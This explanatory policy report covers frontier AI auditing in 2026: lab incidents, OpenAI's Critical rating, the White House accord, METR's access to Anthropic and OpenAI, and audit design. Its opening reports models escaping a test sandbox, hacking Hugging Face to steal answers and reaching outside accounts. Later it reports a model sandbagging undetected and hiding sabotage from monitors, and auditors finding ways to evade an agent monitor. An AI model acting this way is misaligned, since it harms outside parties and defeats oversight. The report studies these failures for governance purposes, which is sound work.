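In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the filters that normally block such tasks. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal server.

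According to OpenAI (2026), the models then found a *zero-day*, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in the program that ran the package server. They used it to get out, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They targeted Hugging Face because it might store the answers to the exercises. They broke into its servers using stolen passwords or keys and further unknown flaws, and took the answers from a production database.

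OpenAI says its security team noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already started to contain the attack when the two companies made contact. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before learning who was responsible. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it.

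The immediate damage was limited, though Booth points out that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm. The incident was the most serious of several that year, including Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations and the British institute's runaway agents. AFP's *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026) reports that in March developers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba found a model trying to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, after it had connected to an outside server without permission.

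AFP also mentions an email that Anthropic's Mythos sent in April to Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company, when the model was supposed to be cut off from the internet. That case is weaker evidence because, as *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) explains, Anthropic had told a model to try to escape, although the email afterwards was unexpected.

#### The model or the laboratory?

The conditions of the OpenAI test give some support to the view that danger depends on context. The company had weakened the safeguards, asked the models to hack and left a route to the outside. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes its normal safeguards would have prevented the incident. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that developers may have to send engineers to a data centre to plug in directly, instead of running hacking tests in the cloud.

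But models behave differently in the same conditions. OpenAI built a simulation based on the incident, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Training can apparently make a model less likely to break out, although Astra might also have been better at recognising that it was being tested.

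Both sides are therefore partly right about July, because the accident required both a capable model with a tendency to cheat and a laboratory that failed to contain it. It matters more for auditing that the dangerous use was the developer's own test. No hospital or bank had bought the prototype, so their regulators would not have examined it, and a public body would have had to look inside OpenAI to do so.

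### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High". The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The framework addresses "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

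A High model significantly increases an existing risk of such harm. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real and critical systems and write working attacks for them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

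OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and on tests by experts. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks models to write attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI made a new set from 20 more recent ones. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In the expert tests, it built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

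This is strong evidence of ability, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence or may have been cautious. Astra's later success against the British institute's hardest network makes the rating more believable, though that network was a simulation without defenders.

#### A rating of ability, not of risk

A Critical rating describes what a model could do "with the right tools and access". It is not an estimate of the chance that anyone will be hurt, and it does not prevent a release. OpenAI released Astra two days later because it judged its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Aviation regulators set a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure, but OpenAI's framework has no equivalent.

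Astra has several layers of safeguards. It refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's test of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems are meant to catch what the model fails to refuse, and at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Restricting access to the strongest tools is partly a control on use, the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer.

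OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but this safeguard is weaker for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes hide sabotage from the internal monitors. OpenAI found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall, but an auditor would have more trouble checking this by reading its reasoning.

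OpenAI wrote the thresholds, judged the evidence and decided that the safeguards were good enough. It can also change the rules. It had promised not to release any model above medium risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it might release even a Critical model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

The April 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In September OpenAI described the two dangers its safeguards had to cover, misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development. It had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. In a governance audit, an outside auditor could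 assess whether OpenAI had followed its own rule by comparing the dates of the test results, the new standards and the training runs.

### Scoring AI again in 2026

The new evidence changes some of the 2024 scores. The revised scores below use the study's scale where possible and are ranges where the answer is still a judgement.

| Factor | 2024 | 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Medium or high | Medium or high | Testers know more about what models can do, but not how often harm will follow |
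| Possible harm to outsiders | Low or high | Medium or high | Models have attacked outside companies, but the worst case is still a judgement |
| Cost of verification | Medium or high | Medium or high | Good tests need realistic networks, and written reasoning has become less reliable evidence |
| Sensitivity of information | Low or high | High | The American framework uses classified tests, and models find unknown flaws in real software |
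| Market concentration | Medium or high | Medium or high | The 2024 score used assumed market shares |
| Scarcity of skills | Medium or high | Medium or high | Model testers are scarce, but auditors of documents are easier to find |
| Public concern | Medium | Medium or high | The incidents drew wide attention, but a new count of news results would be needed to confirm a higher score |

Sensitivity of information is the only factor that has clearly changed on the study's own measure. The study scored it by the strictest secrecy rules that apply to a product, and few applied to AI in 2024. The high score mainly concerns tests of dangerous abilities.

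Raising the lowest score for possible harm from low to medium takes more judgement. The July attack harmed a company that had not agreed to take part in the test, and Astra can attack widely used software. But none of the incidents killed anyone or caused damage on the scale of a plane crash, and there were too few to estimate how likely a disaster is.

With these changes, AI's criticality ranges from 2.25 to 3.00, compared with 1.50 to 3.00 in 2024, and its average for all seven factors ranges from 2.14 to 3.00. The low end of AI's criticality range now equals the score for medical software. A sceptic who still rates the possible harm as low would get 2.00, the same as power-grid cybersecurity and well above company accounts. So the case for direct government involvement in the most sensitive model tests no longer depends on believing in the worst scenarios.

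The scores help a government decide who should carry out an audit, but they do not show that frontier models need licences like those for reactors. A government could have its own testers run hacking evaluations without requiring permission for every release.

The July accident happened during a dangerous experiment at a private laboratory, a situation that none of the nine regimes closely resembles. Gold compares it with research on dangerous viruses, which has strict rules meant to prevent leaks, and notes that no such rules exist for testing AI agents. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told AFP that test environments should be treated like biocontainment laboratories. He also wants developers to keep testing models with weaker safeguards, because that shows what future models will be able to do. Before such a test begins, government inspectors could check how the developer isolates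 it, who can cut the connection and how quickly staff would notice an escape.

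## The White House accord: private auditors and who oversees them

On 29 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. With it, the US government endorsed outside audits of frontier developers but left the work to private organisations. The companies promised to bring in these auditors and have their boards oversee the results. No public body supervises the auditors, and no law obliges the companies to keep their promise.

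### What the companies signed

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
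2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The barrier between the hacking exercises and the internet was the control that failed at OpenAI in July. An internal team could have asked whether the package server offered a way through. An outside auditor could have tried to get through it, or checked whether the internal team had tried. The board committee would have seen both sets of findings.

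Many companies already have an internal audit team for other risks. Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that the team should report to the board, because managers may not pass on bad news about their own work. He also warns that the team could create a false sense of safety. Developers generally expect their own staff to do the first assessment. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process in which internal teams test what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders may check how the company reached its conclusions, or test the model again with their own methods. Only the second approach is likely to reveal a danger that the company's tests could not detect.

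The accord's structure resembles the way large companies check their accounts, but it has no equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. That board registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. National Law Review points out that the accord also does not define an independent auditor, set testing methods or require anyone to publish a report. A company could satisfy it with anything from a short visit to a long investigation.

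Trump called the document "morally binding", but it carries no legal weight, Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. It was still a change of position for the administration. Its officials distrusted many safety evaluators, partly because of the evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

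Earlier voluntary promises have a mixed record. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments to the White House from 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 54%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83.3%. Companies lost marks for promises they kept but didn't disclose, so actual compliance may have been higher. The accord has the same problem, since outsiders cannot tell whether an audit took place if nobody publishes it.

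A company that lied about having an audit might face a case from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue deceptive business practices. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, that Trump announced on 4 October. The group will coordinate with federal agencies and consult companies and the public, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

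### Deadlines and first appointments

The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, CNA reports. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, which is a weaker promise than the others.

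The auditors will therefore have their jobs a month before the standards are due. They can use that month to plan, so the order matters less than who writes the standards. The White House calls them "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. If so, two companies could pass their audits while meeting quite different requirements.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already named evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, along with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

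Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no shares in the company under evaluation. That is a useful minimum, but an auditor can depend on a client in other ways. Accenture announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in Claude's success.

### Four levels of assurance

Eight months before the accord, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed design for private audits of frontier developers. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft and how its managers make safety decisions. Auditors would use confidential information to check the company's claims and compare its practices with outside standards.

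The design has four AI Assurance Levels, which show readers how much an audit can establish. Level 1 is an audit of a particular system over a limited time, close to the best current practice. The auditors see some confidential material but rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they can offer only limited assurance. At level 2, they get deeper access to the organisation and can check more of its statements themselves. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous verification. At level 4, the findings should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors, and governments could rely on them to enforce a treaty.

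Suppose a developer tells its auditors that it has no model stronger than the one on sale. At level 1, the auditors might have to record this claim as an assumption. At level 2, they could check training records and question the engineers. At level 4, they would probably need their own way to account for the company's computing power to rule out a hidden model, since a dishonest company could also hide the records.

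Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They do not think the methods for the highest levels are ready. The accord does not mention levels, and a company that announces an "independent audit" under it does not have to disclose how much the auditors accepted without checking.

### Private auditors or public testers

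Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to carry out audits under public oversight, but Stein and colleagues would keep the most sensitive tests for public bodies or specialists those bodies appoint.

Both proposals would let private auditors review a developer's governance and security, while public institutions set standards and supervise the auditors. Both also treat black-box tests as not enough for serious risks. They differ mainly on who should run deep tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

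Private auditors in the United States are better funded than the government's testing centre. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times what Congress gave the centre for a year, although the commitments may cover several years. Private auditors are also more independent of politicians. In June the White House told the centre to stop publishing, while METR continued to publish criticism of developers.

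The need for secrecy favours government auditors over private ones. A private auditor without security clearance cannot use the classified hacking benchmarks that the June executive order requires. Private groups can also be easier for attackers to target. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

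Britain's institute shows that a government with enough money can recruit good testers, so low public pay is a weaker argument for private auditing there. In the United States, it would be sensible for government staff with security clearances to run the classified tests and for private auditors to do most of the rest. But the auditors would still need a right of access, which neither the accord nor donations of any size give them.

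### What METR learned inside Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys and records of how much code its employees wrote. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's report at length.

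METR found that the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty.

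Outsiders could not have done this work with public data. As Mowshowitz explains, someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could have concluded that Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend. The computing records also let METR reject the explanation that Anthropic had simply begun increasing its training computation faster.

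The employees' own estimates were harder to use. Employees with access to the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These answers are compatible with METR's estimate of a doubling, because a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But an auditor who had only the survey could have greatly overestimated how fast the company was progressing.

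#### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

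Readers can see the benchmark estimate and its uncertainty, but they cannot properly check why METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration. They also cannot follow why METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, because Anthropic redacted that analysis, according to Mowshowitz. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

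Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason not to publish them, but a weaker reason to keep them from a public body bound to secrecy. The accord does not give any such body the full report.

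Anthropic allowed METR to publish unfavourable conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and precision of questions. METR was less critical of the August report, agreeing that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

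Five days after that November review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The public review would have made a different conclusion harder to defend, though the timing does not prove that METR changed the company's position.

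METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It does accept model access and free usage, which it needs for its research. METR therefore has less to lose from an unfavorable report than a paid auditor, but a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

Since October, Anthropic has gone further and given METR staff what it calls employee-like access. Six of them work in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

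### OpenAI's narrower terms

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. The agreements that OpenAI announced in November offer less:

| Assessor | Task | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
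| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study models' internals to monitor and correct training | Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

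Apollo negotiated some useful protections. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, another post by Mowshowitz, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

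OpenAI says these assessments fulfil its commitment under the accord. That is plausible for monitoring and detection, which Apollo and METR will examine. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Nobody on this list would, for example, review its decision to continue parts of Astra's development.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of what the assessors see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who make similar criticisms. Their complaints therefore deserve some caution, but the published terms support the central one.

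Short visits can leave auditors with more material than they can read. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they gave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

A longer visit in the autumn produced a clearer result. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one person to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. In three weeks the pair found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the work began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A narrow assignment can be very useful when auditors have enough time and the company has only one system to fix.

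### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a randomised trial to test what happens when factories no longer choose and pay their auditors, which they published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

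They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In one group, factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. In the other, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other technicians repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

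Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

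Factories in the reformed group also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary between factories). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear the regulator once it received accurate reports.

The trial is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt audits. Which changes helped most is less clear, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A central fund, for example, might have achieved less without repeat measurements.

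AI developers could copy parts of this system fairly easily. All of them could pay into a common fund, much as American nuclear operators pay for the NRC, and a public institute could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests. Random assignment would be harder because there are few qualified evaluators and they specialise, so a lottery might send a biology team to examine network security. A regulator could instead choose the auditor for each subject.

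Paying auditors for accuracy would be even harder, because nobody knows an AI model's true risk well enough to check the auditor's estimate against it. A regulator could check smaller facts, such as whether the auditor noticed a weakness that the regulator had planted in a test system.

The trial also studied paid auditors, whereas METR takes no fees. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose METR and control its access, so it has a different reason to stay on good terms with them. Its published criticism suggests it has resisted this pressure so far. A commercial firm that depends on the next contract may find that harder.

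### Putting public authority behind the auditors

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates frontier developers but does not require an outside audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each major new model, a report that covers, among other things, how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full text for five years. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

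New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Receiving an unfavourable audit report would not be an offence under either law, but the report could give officials evidence that a developer had broken its own published rules.

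California came closer to mandatory audits in 2024 with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted report and give the attorney general the full version on request.

Another approach is to license the auditors. The original version of California's SB 813, which state Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage caused by their models. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would also rely on licensed verification organisations.

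| Arrangement | Who approves the auditor? | Who pays? | What do others see? | What follows a bad report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | The company, unless the auditor works free | No duty to publish | The board committee should ensure repairs |
| California's 2025 law | No audit required | The company, if it uses evaluators | A safety framework and reports on new models | A penalty only if the company broke the law or its framework |
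| New York's RAISE Act | No audit required | The company, if it uses evaluators | Safety plans; incidents go to the state | A penalty only if the company broke the law |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The company chooses, under state rules | The company | A redacted report; the attorney general can get the full one | The attorney general could sue over violations |
| SB 813 (original version) | The attorney general | The company | The certifying body reports to the state every year | The company could lose its certificate and legal defence |

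The state can revoke a careless auditor's licence. But if developers can choose among several licensed auditors, they have a reason to pick the most lenient, especially if certification would give them a legal defence. To counter this, the attorney general would have to compare the auditors' findings and revoke the licences of those that missed obvious problems. Having the state assign auditors, as in Gujarat, would remove the incentive more directly.

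Had a rule like SB 1047's on full reports applied to METR's assessment of Anthropic, a public official could have read the bottleneck analysis without revealing it to competitors. The official would also have needed staff who could judge whether METR had interpreted the analysis correctly.
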